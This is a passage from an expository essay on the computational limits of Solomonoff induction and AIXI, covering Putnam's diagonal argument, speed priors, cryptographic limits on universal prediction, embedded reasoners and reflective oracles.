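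In another respect, the bit counts are too low. An ordinary computer would have to store at least 2 to the power of 10⁵⁰ amplitudes to represent an arbitrary quantum state of the Earth, even if each atom had only two states. Vazza's totals make sense only for a quantum computer or for a simulation that ignores most quantum effects.

### When a calculation can skip ahead

These estimates assume that the simulator goes through every step, which is sometimes unnecessary. For a single planet orbiting a star, Newton's laws give a formula for the planet's position on any date, so the simulator doesn't have to calculate its position on all the days before. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s that many natural systems have no such shortcut. He calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as running it for a million steps.

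Wolfram studied rows of black and white cells that change color together at each step. A cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can be colored in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbors are black now. This rule has a simple shortcut. After t steps, a cell is black if it and the t cells on each side of it all started black.

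Rule 110 is different because it can simulate any computer. A general shortcut for it would give the results of other programs without running them. Wolfram conjectured from experiments that most of the complicated-looking rules are irreducible, but proofs are rare. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that the definition of irreducibility is also somewhat loose, since it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different machines.

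*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, an earlier paper by Israeli and Goldenfeld, examines whether irreducible systems become predictable when one ignores some details. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighboring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a simpler rule that correctly predicted the blocks. Running the original rule and then grouping the cells had to give the same result as grouping the cells first and then running the simpler rule. They found groupings that worked for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16 have no such grouping or just need larger blocks than their computers could test.

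Their best example is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. They divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block black only if all three cells are black. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in the previous step, which can come only from seven, which can come only from nine. A block is therefore black after three steps only if it and both neighboring blocks were black at the start. This is rule 128, so its shortcut also applies to the blocks of rule 146.

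However, the simplified model counts all seven other patterns within a block as white. If the row starts with random colors, the chance of a given block being black after 30 steps is 8⁻²¹, or about one in 10¹⁹. The model therefore almost always predicts white, which is correct but doesn't identify which of the seven patterns the block contains.

The result for rule 110 is weaker still, although *Prediction* reports that the rule becomes "relatively simple and predictable" when simplified. The predictable model that Israeli and Goldenfeld found shows only that rule 110 never produces the pattern white, black, white, black, white, which they admit is trivial. Their work proves that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but those may not be the features we care about.

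### What physicists gain and give up

Researchers have found more shortcuts for predicting physical systems than for predicting rule 110. Engineers can predict the pressure in a room from its volume, its temperature and the amount of air, without following 10²⁵ molecules. Vazza estimates that around 10¹⁷ bits are enough to describe the statistical evolution of the cosmic web, the large-scale network of galaxies and gas, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰ times fewer than in his full simulation of the universe. Methods that use random sampling can also calculate some properties of quantum systems, such as their lowest energy, in a reasonable time. Lloyd notes that these methods typically consider only a restricted class of quantum states.

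These models usually lack the exact guarantee that Israeli and Goldenfeld demanded of theirs. Physicists often derive them with approximations whose errors nobody can bound, then rely on experiments to learn where they work. Models at different levels can also contradict each other. Demski and Garrabrant point out in the MIRI essay that such a conflict may be harmless, because the high-level model is known to be approximate, or may mean that one of the models needs revision.

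A Bayesian can measure part of what we lose by using an approximate model. Suppose a sensitive pressure gauge has a last digit that fluctuates with the motion of individual molecules. The gas laws predict the other digits but leave all ten values of the last one equally likely, which adds about 3.3 bits of log loss per reading. In a deterministic world, the complete theory would avoid this loss, but only by tracking the molecules, and few people would think the last digit was worth that much computation.

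Approximate models can also take more bits to write down than the fundamental laws. Hutter guessed that the known laws of physics would fit on about ten pages, while large climate models contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code and cover only one planet. Chemistry, biology and economics need further models, each with its own measured constants. Scientists accept this much longer collection because they can run it, although the Solomonoff prior would give more weight to the ten pages of laws.

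## What is lost when universal induction has to be computed?

Simulating one physical theory could take more computation than the universe has ever performed, and Solomonoff's reasoner has to run every rival theory as well. A bigger computer wouldn't be enough, because no program, however slow, can learn every pattern that programs can produce. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963.

### A sequence that defeats any predictor

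Putnam was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to turn induction into a formal logic. Putnam wanted a universal method to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could follow it. He proved that no method meets both conditions.

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor, we can build a binary sequence one symbol at a time, starting from the empty string. At each step, we run the predictor on the string so far and append whichever symbol it gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two probabilities are equal. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit per symbol forever, while a predictor that used the sequence's own program would lose nothing.

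(A program that can calculate the probabilities only to any desired precision may be unable to tell 0.5 from a slightly larger number. It can instead write a symbol whose probability it has confirmed to be below 0.51, which still costs the predictor at least 0.97 bits.)

Laplace's rule is a simple example. It starts by giving heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, and the recipe breaks the tie by choosing tails. The rule then gives heads a probability of 1/3, so the recipe chooses heads, the less likely outcome. The probabilities are now equal again, so the recipe chooses tails. Continuing this way produces the alternating coin, on which Laplace's rule never does better than guessing. A programmer could add the alternating pattern to the hypotheses, and the new predictor would soon learn it. But the new predictor is also computable, so the recipe produces another sequence on which it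 does no better than guessing.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that the argument also proves that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior. If a program could compute it, the recipe would yield a computable sequence whose first n symbols had a Solomonoff probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. But some program of fixed length L prints that sequence, so by dominance the probability never falls below 2⁻ᴸ. These two bounds contradict each other once n is greater than L.

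### Programs that get stuck

A universal mixture is defined by a list of all computable predictors and a weight for each, but no program can produce that list. Some programs give sensible probabilities for a million strings and then run forever on the next one, and no general test can detect them. If a program could list all the predictors that halt on every input, and no others, it could also compute their mixture, and Putnam's argument rules out a computable mixture of all computable predictors.

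Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made this part of Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970 by keeping the programs that get stuck. A program that prints 110 and then runs forever without printing anything else contributes to the probability of 110 but not to that of 1100 or 1101, so the probabilities of the two continuations can add up to less than the probability of 110. An assignment of probabilities that allows such shortfalls is called a semimeasure. The toy machine with three universes had a shortfall because 19/32 of its tapes printed nothing, so its probabilities for a first symbol of 0 or 1 added up to only 13/32 until we rescaled them.

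Levin's class contains the semi-computable semimeasures, those whose values a program can approach from below. For the Solomonoff prior, a program runs all other programs in parallel and adds 2^(−length) whenever one of them has printed the string x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x). A program can list this whole class, since it no longer has to check that anything keeps running. The mixture of all its members is also semi-computable, so it belongs to the class. Putnam's recipe doesn't work on this mixture, because an estimate that is below one half so far may still rise.

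### Predictions that never settle for certain

This approach works for the probabilities of whole strings, but a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of both keep rising as the computer finds more programs, so their ratio can rise or fall.

Suppose the computer first finds a 10-bit program that prints x followed by 1. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 100%. A year later, a slow 7-bit program finishes printing x followed by 0. It has eight times the weight, so the estimate drops to 1/9. A century later, a 5-bit program prints x followed by 1, and the estimate rises to 33/41, or about 80%. The prediction is limit-computable because the estimates eventually converge to it, but no program can calculate how long to wait for a given accuracy, since the prediction would otherwise be computable.

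Sterkenburg adapts Putnam's recipe to prove that the predictions can't be semi-computable. If they were, a program could write 1s until it had confirmed that the predictor gave another 1 a probability above one half, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. Each wait would end, because "all 1s from here on" is a computable pattern that the predictor must be able to learn. The whole sequence would be computable, but the predictor would give the wrong symbol a probability above one half infinitely often, which contradicts its guarantee on computable sequences.

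Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, found that AIXI is harder still.

| What we want to know | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|
| The Solomonoff prior of a string | Approach it from below |
| The Solomonoff probability of the next symbol | Approach it in the limit |
| The same probability without the programs that get stuck | Not even approach it in the limit, for some universal machines |
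| AIXI's best action, by the original definition with no final step | Not even approach it in the limit, for some universal machines |
| An action within a fixed margin of the best, by a revised definition | Approach it in the limit |

AIXI's original definition counts rewards only from environments that keep producing observations forever, which is a difficulty because a program can't confirm that another program will never get stuck. The revised definition also counts rewards received before an environment stops. A second difficulty is that when two actions are equally good, the order of their estimated values may keep changing, and the program may keep switching between them forever. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within, say, 0.01 of the best can stop switching once its estimates are accurate enough.

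Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal must at least be limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it and it would be useless in practice. Sterkenburg doubts that this is enough, because someone who has to predict tomorrow's weather must stop the computer and use the current estimate. If a program can decide when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's recipe produces a sequence that it fails to predict. If no program can decide, nobody can follow the procedure.

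### Approximations that disagree forever

Stopping early also weakens the usual defence of choosing a universal machine arbitrarily, which is that the choice matters less and less as data accumulate. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so by the merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, each assigns probability 1 to the two sets of predictions converging.

Computable approximations to Solomonoff induction are not guaranteed to agree eventually, even when they see the same data. Each gives probability zero to at least one infinite computable sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. For example, suppose a coin always alternates between heads and tails. Laplace's rule will give heads a probability that approaches 1/2, while a mixture of Laplace's rule and the alternating pattern will become nearly certain of each next flip.

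Sterkenburg credits the philosopher Sven Neth with turning this into a dilemma in 2023. Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the objection that it is uncomputable by pointing to approximations, and the objection that its choice of universal machine is arbitrary by pointing to convergence. They can't use both answers, because the approximations may not converge.

A defender could accept only approximations that agree about which sequences have probability zero. But any such group would rule out some computable pattern in advance, which Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid. A defender could also say that the reasoner believes the ideal prior and uses the approximation only for calculations. But it is hard to see what would make this true if all of a physical reasoner's predictions came from the approximation.

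### Strong predictors have to be long

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that no short and elegant program can learn all reasonably simple patterns, even if it is allowed to miss some complicated ones. The result holds even though he gives the predictor unlimited time and data, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

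In the proof, the program that generates Putnam's defeating sequence consists of the predictor plus a few fixed instructions that run it and write the opposite of each symbol it predicts. So every predictor fails on a sequence whose shortest program is at most a constant number of bits longer than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to 1,000 bits must therefore be at least 1,000 bits long, minus that constant.

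Legg also shows that such predictors exist and need not be much longer than this. Let h be the number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that keep printing forever. A predictor that contains h can run all the programs of up to 1,000 bits side by side. Before each prediction, it waits until h of them have printed as far as the next symbol, then copies that symbol from one that agrees with the observations. Eventually, only programs that print forever get that far, and only correct ones still agree with the observations. Storing h takes at most about 1,021 bits. But no general method can calculate h, so the proof doesn't provide a way to write the predictor.

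Simple predictors can still learn many complicated sequences. One that looks for repetition will learn any repeating string, even if the repeated block takes a billion bits to describe. Legg's theorem applies only to learning every sequence up to some level of complexity.

To learn everything as simple as the invented 8,008,000-bit hypothesis for real physics, a predictor would need to be about a megabyte long, which is shorter than many ordinary programs. But it has to be the right program, and proof gives limited help in finding it. A proof that a program learns every sequence with complexity up to n bits would also prove that the program can't be shortened to much less than n bits. By Chaitin's theorem, a formal system can't prove this beyond a certain n. Legg concludes that the most powerful predictors are beyond the reach of mathematical analysis.

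His argument also works for running time, because writing the opposite symbol takes almost no time. A predictor that learns everything programs can generate within some time limit must itself use about that much time. The known methods need far more.

### The price of trying every short program

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI. It competes only with programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle, where a cycle is one action and one observation. These programs are complete strategies for acting, not hypotheses about the world. In each cycle, AIXItl runs all of them and copies the action of the most promising one.

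No program can calculate the expected rewards that AIXI uses, so the program with the best action is hard to identify. Hutter therefore has each program output an estimate of its future reward along with its action. A bad program could win by reporting an enormous reward, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that they never overestimate. Before it starts, it checks every string up to a certain length to see whether it is such a proof, and keeps the programs whose proofs are valid.

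Each cycle then takes around t × 2ˡ steps. Suppose l is 100 bits and t is one million. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, which is hardly enough for a useful program. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings of that length, so one cycle takes about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 40 billion years to choose its first action, almost three times the age of the universe. If l were 400 bits, or 50 characters, one cycle would take more steps than Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations the universe could have performed since the Big Bang.

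Faster computers hardly help, since each doubling of a machine's speed adds only one bit to the length of program it can handle. A machine a million times faster could handle programs of 120 bits instead of 100.

Checking the proofs takes even longer. If the proofs are P bits long, it takes on the order of P² × 2ᴾ steps, and a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Even for proofs of 1,000 bits, this is about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

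Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate of its reward is always at least as high as that of any program that meets the limits and has a short enough proof that its estimate is not too high. He takes this to mean that if a computable solution to the problem of artificial intelligence exists, AIXItl is one. This conclusion assumes that a program that chooses good actions can also prove a high estimate of its reward in reasonable time. AIXItl would not select a program that chose excellent actions but could not do this. Hutter acknowledges the problem, though he doubts that finding a good action and justifying it are ever completely separate.

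### Charging programs for their running time

AIXItl treats all programs within its time limit alike and excludes everything slower. A speed prior instead reduces a program's weight gradually as its running time increases. Schmidhuber proposed the original version in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyzed it together with a simpler version of their own:

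S(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / t(p, x), summed over the programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling the running time halves a program's weight, just as adding one bit does. The one-line program that counts to 2⁴⁰⁰ before printing anything therefore weighs as little as if it were 400 bits longer.

Schmidhuber's version comes from a search method that works in phases. In phase i, every program of up to i bits runs for 2^(i − length) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets two. The prior gives more weight to strings that appear in early phases. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, this amounts to using 2^(−2 × length) in the formula above, so each extra bit of length divides a program's weight by four instead of two.

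The time penalty does little harm to prediction. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates a sequence deterministically and takes n⁴ steps to print n symbols. Printing a million symbols takes 10²⁴ steps, which adds a penalty of about 80 bits. A reasoner using the simpler speed prior will guess wrong at most about 1,080 times in the first million symbols, compared with at most 1,000 for Solomonoff's reasoner. Unlike Solomonoff's limit, this one grows with n, but only logarithmically.

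Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for laws that involve chance, provided that a program can estimate the law's probabilities in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If someone who knew the law would make E wrong guesses, the reasoner should expect to make at most

2D + 2√(E × D)

more than that. For Solomonoff's reasoner and a 1,000-bit law, D is about 693. With a running time of n⁴ and a million observations, and ignoring constants, it is about 750 for the speed prior. If E is 100,000, the limit rises from about 18,000 extra wrong guesses to 18,800.

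Filan and colleagues couldn't prove a similar result for Schmidhuber's version, because a typical record of n coin flips adds about n bits to the program that prints it. His prior penalizes each bit twice, which may add another n bits of log loss, so the proof gives no useful limit on the loss. They suspect that his prior really predicts such sequences less well.

Schmidhuber's version has the advantage in computing time.

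| | Solomonoff prior | Simpler speed prior | Schmidhuber's speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program with L bits and t steps | 2⁻ᴸ | 2⁻ᴸ / t | about 2⁻²ᴸ / t |
| What it provably learns | Every computable law | Every law that a program can estimate in polynomial time | Every sequence without randomness that a program can print in polynomial time |
| Time needed to approximate it for any string of n symbols | No program can | Doubly exponential, like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ | Exponential, like 2ⁿ |
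| Time needed if a polynomial-time program generates the string | No program can | Exponential | Polynomial |

The simpler version takes so long because there are many long programs. After k phases, the programs not yet counted could still contribute about 2/k to the total, while a typical string of n symbols has a probability of only about 2⁻ⁿ. The computer must therefore run for about 2ⁿ phases, each roughly twice as long as the last. In Schmidhuber's version, the uncounted contribution shrinks like 2⁻ᵏ, so a number of phases proportional to n is enough.

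"Polynomial" in the last cell describes only how the time grows with the number of symbols. The time bound in the proof also includes a factor of about 2²ᴸ, which is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for a sequence with a 100-bit program (L = 100).

Neither speed prior can be computed in polynomial time for every string. If one could, Putnam's recipe would produce a polynomial-time sequence that defeated it, but both priors provably learn all such sequences. Filan and colleagues compare their prior with a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which runs in polynomial time. The user of Vovk's method has to fix a time limit for the hypotheses in advance, and the method has no guarantee for a law that takes longer to compute.

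### Should slow laws of physics get less weight?

One common objection to speed priors is that the difficulty of simulating a law isn't evidence against it. Physicists don't consider a theory less likely because its equations are hard to solve, and quantum mechanics may be true even though ordinary computers take exponentially long to simulate it.

The size of the penalty depends on how much of the world the hypothesis describes. If simulating an experiment with 300 particles takes 2³⁰⁰ steps, quantum mechanics incurs a 300-bit penalty. A rival theory that predicted each measurement one bit worse would lose its 300-bit advantage after 300 measurements. But if an ordinary computer had to update 2 to the power of 10⁵⁰ amplitudes to simulate the Earth, the penalty would be about 10⁵⁰ bits. A webcam delivers at most about 220 million bits per second, so its pictures would need at least 10³⁴ years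 to outweigh that penalty.

A reasoner with a speed prior would therefore prefer a physics in which quantum mechanics holds exactly for small experiments and rules that take less computation apply everywhere else. It could learn that a quantum computer with 300 particles works. But a hypothesis on which 400 particles also work would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as long to compute, assuming that no shortcut exists, and the prior would reduce its weight by the same factor. Even after seeing the smaller machine work, the reasoner would give odds of about 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 that the larger one fails, reduced slightly by the few bits needed to specify where quantum mechanics stops, and few physicists would be that confident.

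Schmidhuber accepted this consequence. He predicted that large quantum computers would not work well, because they would need exponentially growing resources, and that the apparent randomness of quantum events would turn out to come from a fast program. In 1997 he had ignored running time, but for the speed prior he assumed that whatever process computes the universe has limited resources. The prior is therefore a bold hypothesis about physics and no longer a neutral starting point.

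Defining the prior with a quantum computer would remove most of the penalty. The 10¹²⁰ operations in Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe would add a penalty of 399 bits, far less than Hutter's guess of 160,000 bits for the laws of physics. But the choice between an ordinary computer and a quantum one can change a hypothesis's weight by 10⁵⁰ bits or more. The best reason to choose a quantum computer is that quantum mechanics seems to be true, but that is one of the things the reasoner was supposed to find out.

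### Universal prediction would break secret codes

A method might avoid trying all the programs one by one, but cryptography gives a strong reason to doubt that it could be both fast and universal.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse for typical inputs. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be an example, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. If one-way functions exist, programmers can use them to build a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short secret key into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips.

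Suppose the generator takes 10,000 bits to write down and its key has 256 bits. Solomonoff's reasoner would guess wrong at most 10,256 times and then predict every later symbol correctly. A fast predictor would get about 500,000 of the first million symbols wrong, because doing noticeably better would distinguish the string from coin flips. The reasoner would in effect have broken the code, which a fast predictor could not do by trying every key because there are about 10⁷⁷ of them.

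Conversely, if one-way functions did not exist, nearly optimal prediction would be possible for data from any efficient source. Russell Impagliazzo and Levin outlined a method for this, called "universal extrapolation", in 1990. It uses a function that takes a program and some random bits and outputs the string that the program prints within a time limit. This function is easy to compute. If it weren't one-way, a fast algorithm could take the observed string and find a typical input that produces it. Running that program a little further would yield a prediction, and repeating the process would show how often each symbol comes next. Reversing the function would therefore serve much the same purpose as Bayes' rule, without checking each hypothesis in turn.

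According to Hirahara and Nanashima, the outline contained no formal statements. Their *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023) develops a general framework for building strong learning algorithms on the assumption that one-way functions don't exist. Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a possible situation in which many problems are hard in typical cases but one-way functions don't exist. Computer scientists had thought of it as the worst of both worlds, with neither fast algorithms nor secure codes, but the paper shows that it would at least allow very good learning. Later work derives efficient universal prediction from a different assumption, that a fast program can estimate the length of the shortest fast program for a string.

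If one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor can match Solomonoff's on every efficient source. Their existence is unproven, but nearly all modern encryption relies on it. The limit applies even when the true program is one of the reasoner's hypotheses (the realizable case) and is short and fast.

Nature need not be as hard to predict as a code, which is designed to hide its pattern. Scientists have found many physical laws, including those that govern planets and falling apples. But if the seeming randomness of quantum events came from a strong pseudorandom generator, as Schmidhuber's proposal allows, physicists might never discover the generator, although Solomonoff's reasoner would.

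### Does the ideal still guide practice?

Defenders of Solomonoff induction treat all this as the ordinary gap between an ideal and its applications. Grau-Moya and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg quotes, wrote in 2024 that Solomonoff induction "arguably solved the century-old induction problem". Researchers usually approximate it by limiting the number of steps each program may take. Raising the limit without bound recovers the original theory, so higher limits give better approximations in a clear sense.

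The theory has also inspired useful work. Filan and colleagues mention a learning agent based on AIXI and a method that groups files by how well they compress together. Legg notes that two established statistical methods, which choose the model that gives the shortest description of the data, can be seen as approximations to Solomonoff's predictor.

Sterkenburg accepts that the theory may have inspired researchers, but he doubts that it can guide their work. He points out that any computable predictor can count as an approximation, because someone can design a universal machine that uses its whole initial budget to imitate that predictor and gets to other programs only later. Anyone who advises researchers to approximate the ideal must therefore explain why some machines are better than others, but the theorems about universal prediction apply equally to all of them. He argues that the only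 advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks whether all the math was needed for that.

His main example is a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues on why neural networks, which learn by adjusting millions of numerical settings, often predict well on new data. They chose a network's settings at random and recorded which function it computed. Functions that a standard compression method could describe briefly came up far more often than complicated ones. They saw a similarity to the Solomonoff prior and suggested that the theory might help explain the networks' success.

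Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but rejects the comparison. The networks favor patterns that have short descriptions under one type of compression method, and other methods favor other patterns. The useful question is which kinds of data suit that preference, and calling it an approximation to universal simplicity doesn't answer that.

Sterkenburg has the stronger argument about guarantees, since by Putnam's theorem every computable approximation must lose the guarantee that made Solomonoff's predictor special. But he may underestimate what the mathematics can still contribute. Filan and colleagues adapted the proof that Solomonoff's predictor works by adding a penalty for computation time, and obtained a computable prior with a guarantee for a definite class of laws. Their result is more informative than the advice to "include as many hypotheses as possible", because it identifies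 which laws the reasoner will learn and how much the time penalty can worsen its predictions. It also fits Sterkenburg's own advice, since they first chose a bias toward fast programs and then worked out when that bias succeeds.

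## Can a reasoner inside the universe hold that universe as a hypothesis?

The guarantees for speed priors apply when some fairly fast program gives the right probabilities for the observations. An embedded reasoner is a physical part of the world it reasons about. It has a special reason to doubt that such a program exists, because its own computation is one of the processes in that world and takes longer than any single hypothesis it can run.

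Soares turned this into an argument in 2015. Suppose that a Solomonoff reasoner considers only programs shorter than l bits that take at most t steps between one observation and the next. The argument then has four steps:

1. The reasoner runs many such programs before each observation, so it takes more than t steps per turn.
2. The universe computes everything inside it, including the reasoner, so the universe also takes more than t steps per turn.
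3. The reasoner gives no weight to programs that take more than t steps per turn.
4. The reasoner therefore gives no weight to the program of its own universe, and so assigns "zero probability to its own existence".

Raising the limit doesn't help. In the AIXItl example, the limit was a million steps per turn, but simulating a universe that contains the machine would take at least 10³⁰ times as many. Doubling the limit roughly doubles the machine's own running time, so the simulation would still exceed the limit by about the same factor.

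### A slow universe can be easy to predict

The argument shows that the class contains no program that simulates the whole universe step by step, including the reasoner. Realizability therefore fails in the descriptive sense, though it can still hold in the predictive sense if a program that needs little computation predicts what the reasoner observes.

Suppose the reasoner's only sensor is a camera pointed at a wall clock. The universe also contains galaxies and the reasoner's own processor, but a short, fast program can generate the camera's images of the clock. The reasoner will soon predict its observations almost perfectly, while giving no weight to any universe that contains it.

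In another example, a lamp wired to the reasoner's output replaces the clock. Before each observation, a device reads the reasoner's forecast and, following Putnam's recipe, switches the lamp on only if the reasoner expects it to be off. The reasoner loses at least one bit on every observation, so by the regret bound no program within the limit can predict the lamp. The device's rule can be stated in one sentence, but applying it requires the reasoner's forecast, which takes more than t steps to compute.

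So even if the universe takes more than t steps, a program that needs little computation may give the same observations, as one does for the clock. No such program exists for the lamp. The two cases differ in how much the observations depend on the reasoner's own calculations. Tomorrow's weather hardly depends on them, but the price of a share may depend on them heavily if other traders can see the reasoner's forecasts.

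An agent's computation can also affect its environment. Soares describes a game in which an agent can take one prize from a box or crack the box open and take ten. Cracking it takes a lot of computation, which heats the agent, and a thermometer destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. In AIXI's framework, the environment receives only the agent's actions, so no hypothesis can make the prizes depend on how long the agent thought. An agent that also observed its own temperature could learn a simple rule, such as "long calculations ruin the prizes", without simulating its own processor.

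### Fitting a universe into a head

Demski and Garrabrant make a related argument about memory instead of time. They write in the MIRI essay, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." They reason that an agent is part of its environment, so a fully detailed model of the environment must include a fully detailed model of the agent. That self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent, although it is only one part of the agent.

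This reasoning treats the length of a description as if it were the size of the thing described. If a short program generates the universe, that program may fit inside a small part of the universe.

Nor does a description that includes itself have to contain an endless series of smaller copies. Consider this instruction:

Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

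Anyone who follows the instruction reproduces it in full. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine. The logician Stephen Kleene proved more generally that a program can always obtain its own code and use it in further calculations. A reasoner can likewise store a description of its universe with a gap where the description itself would appear, plus an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of the description.

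A reasoner's limited memory prevents it from exactly describing most possible states of its universe, but not necessarily all of them. If a universe has a million cells, each on or off, and the reasoner's memory occupies a thousand of them, then the memory has 2^(1,000) possible states and the universe has 2^(1,000,000). Under any fixed code, the memory can therefore exactly describe at most one in 2^(999,000) of the universe's possible states.

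But the reasoner needs to describe only its universe's actual state. If the universe began with a simple pattern and follows simple deterministic rules, then the pattern, the rules and the number of steps so far describe its present state completely. Even after 10⁶⁰ steps, that number takes only 200 bits to write down. The description doesn't mention the reasoner, because running the rules would produce the reasoner along with everything else.

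Whether a description of our own universe would fit in a reasoner's memory is an empirical question. Hutter's ten pages of code for the known laws would fit on any phone. The initial state might be equally simple, or it might contain more information than any brain could hold.

### Holding a theory without being able to run it

The remaining obstacle is irreflexivity, the inability of a reasoner to hold and compute a hypothesis that requires more computation than the reasoner itself uses. Suppose a reasoner tries to predict its next observation by simulating its whole universe up to that moment. The simulation includes the reasoner, which is running the same simulation. If the reasoner has only s steps per turn, it cannot finish in time, because simulating each of those steps and everything else in the universe takes more than s steps. A shortcut might avoid this in some universes, but the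 lamp shows that no shortcut works in all of them, since any forecast the reasoner finishes in time will determine what the device does.

The reasoner could still run the simulation slowly if it had enough memory. If each simulated year took ten years, after a decade the reasoner would have reproduced its first year, including its own simulation of the first five weeks. Each nested simulation covers a tenth as much time as the one containing it, so the levels soon shrink to nothing and there is no infinite regress. The reasoner could test its theory against old records this way, but it would fall further behind the present every year.

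Even unlimited time wouldn't help if the forecast changes the outcome. The MIRI essay gives the example of someone mapping the final route of a road that is still being built. The builders will see the map and make the road differ from it, so every possible map will be wrong, even though the road itself is easy to draw.

A reasoner can therefore write down a theory even when irreflexivity prevents it from computing the theory's consequences. A physicist could have the correct laws and initial state of the universe in a notebook and still be unable to predict what will happen next. This is called logical uncertainty.

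### Worlds that contain other reasoners

Other reasoners create the same difficulty, because each may be as powerful as the one trying to predict it. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where each player predicts the other by running the other's program. The first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever finishes.

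AIXI, an ideal reasoner, faces the problem in another form. Its hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute its actions, so a world that contains a second AIXI lies outside the first one's hypothesis class. There is no obvious way to fix this by enlarging the class, because an agent that reasons about a larger class usually has to be even more powerful, which puts it outside that class too.

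Game theorists met this difficulty in the 1990s. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who repeat a game forever can learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays whatever is best given their current beliefs. The theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that the players' priors must not rule out how the others really play. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for players who consider every strategy in the class possible.

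Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3/4 if they cooperate and 1/4 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. One such class consists of strategies that cooperate until some round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A Bayesian who expects an opponent from this class will also do best with a strategy from it.

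Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding one more strategy to the class can put the best response outside it again. Their example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If the opponent might be playing tit-for-tat, resuming cooperation after a defection can be worthwhile, and no strategy in the original class does that.

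### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's solution uses reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't. An ordinary oracle might determine whether programs halt, but it can't do this for programs that use the oracle itself. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that use it, because it sometimes answers at random.

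A question to the oracle names a program, an input and a number p, and asks whether the program prints 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may flip coins and may consult the oracle itself. The oracle must follow two rules:

- If the program prints 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is always yes.
- If the program prints 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is always no.

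In every other case, the oracle may answer yes, no, or either at random. This freedom prevents paradoxes. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The program would always print 0 if the answer were always yes, and always print 1 if it were always no, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Neither rule then applies, so the random answer is allowed.

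| Program that asks about its own chance of printing 1 | Value of p | How often the oracle may say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Prints 0 after a yes and 1 after a no | 0.5 | 50% of the time |
| Prints 0 after a yes and 1 after a no | 0.7 | 30% of the time |
| Prints 1 after a yes and 0 after a no | 0.5 | Always, never, or 50% of the time |
| Never prints anything | 0.5 | Any percentage of the time |

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle satisfies the rules for all programs at once. As the last row shows, it also handles programs that get stuck, which had forced Levin to allow probabilities that don't add up to one. It assigns the missing probability to an output of 0 or 1, so every program has a complete set of predictions.

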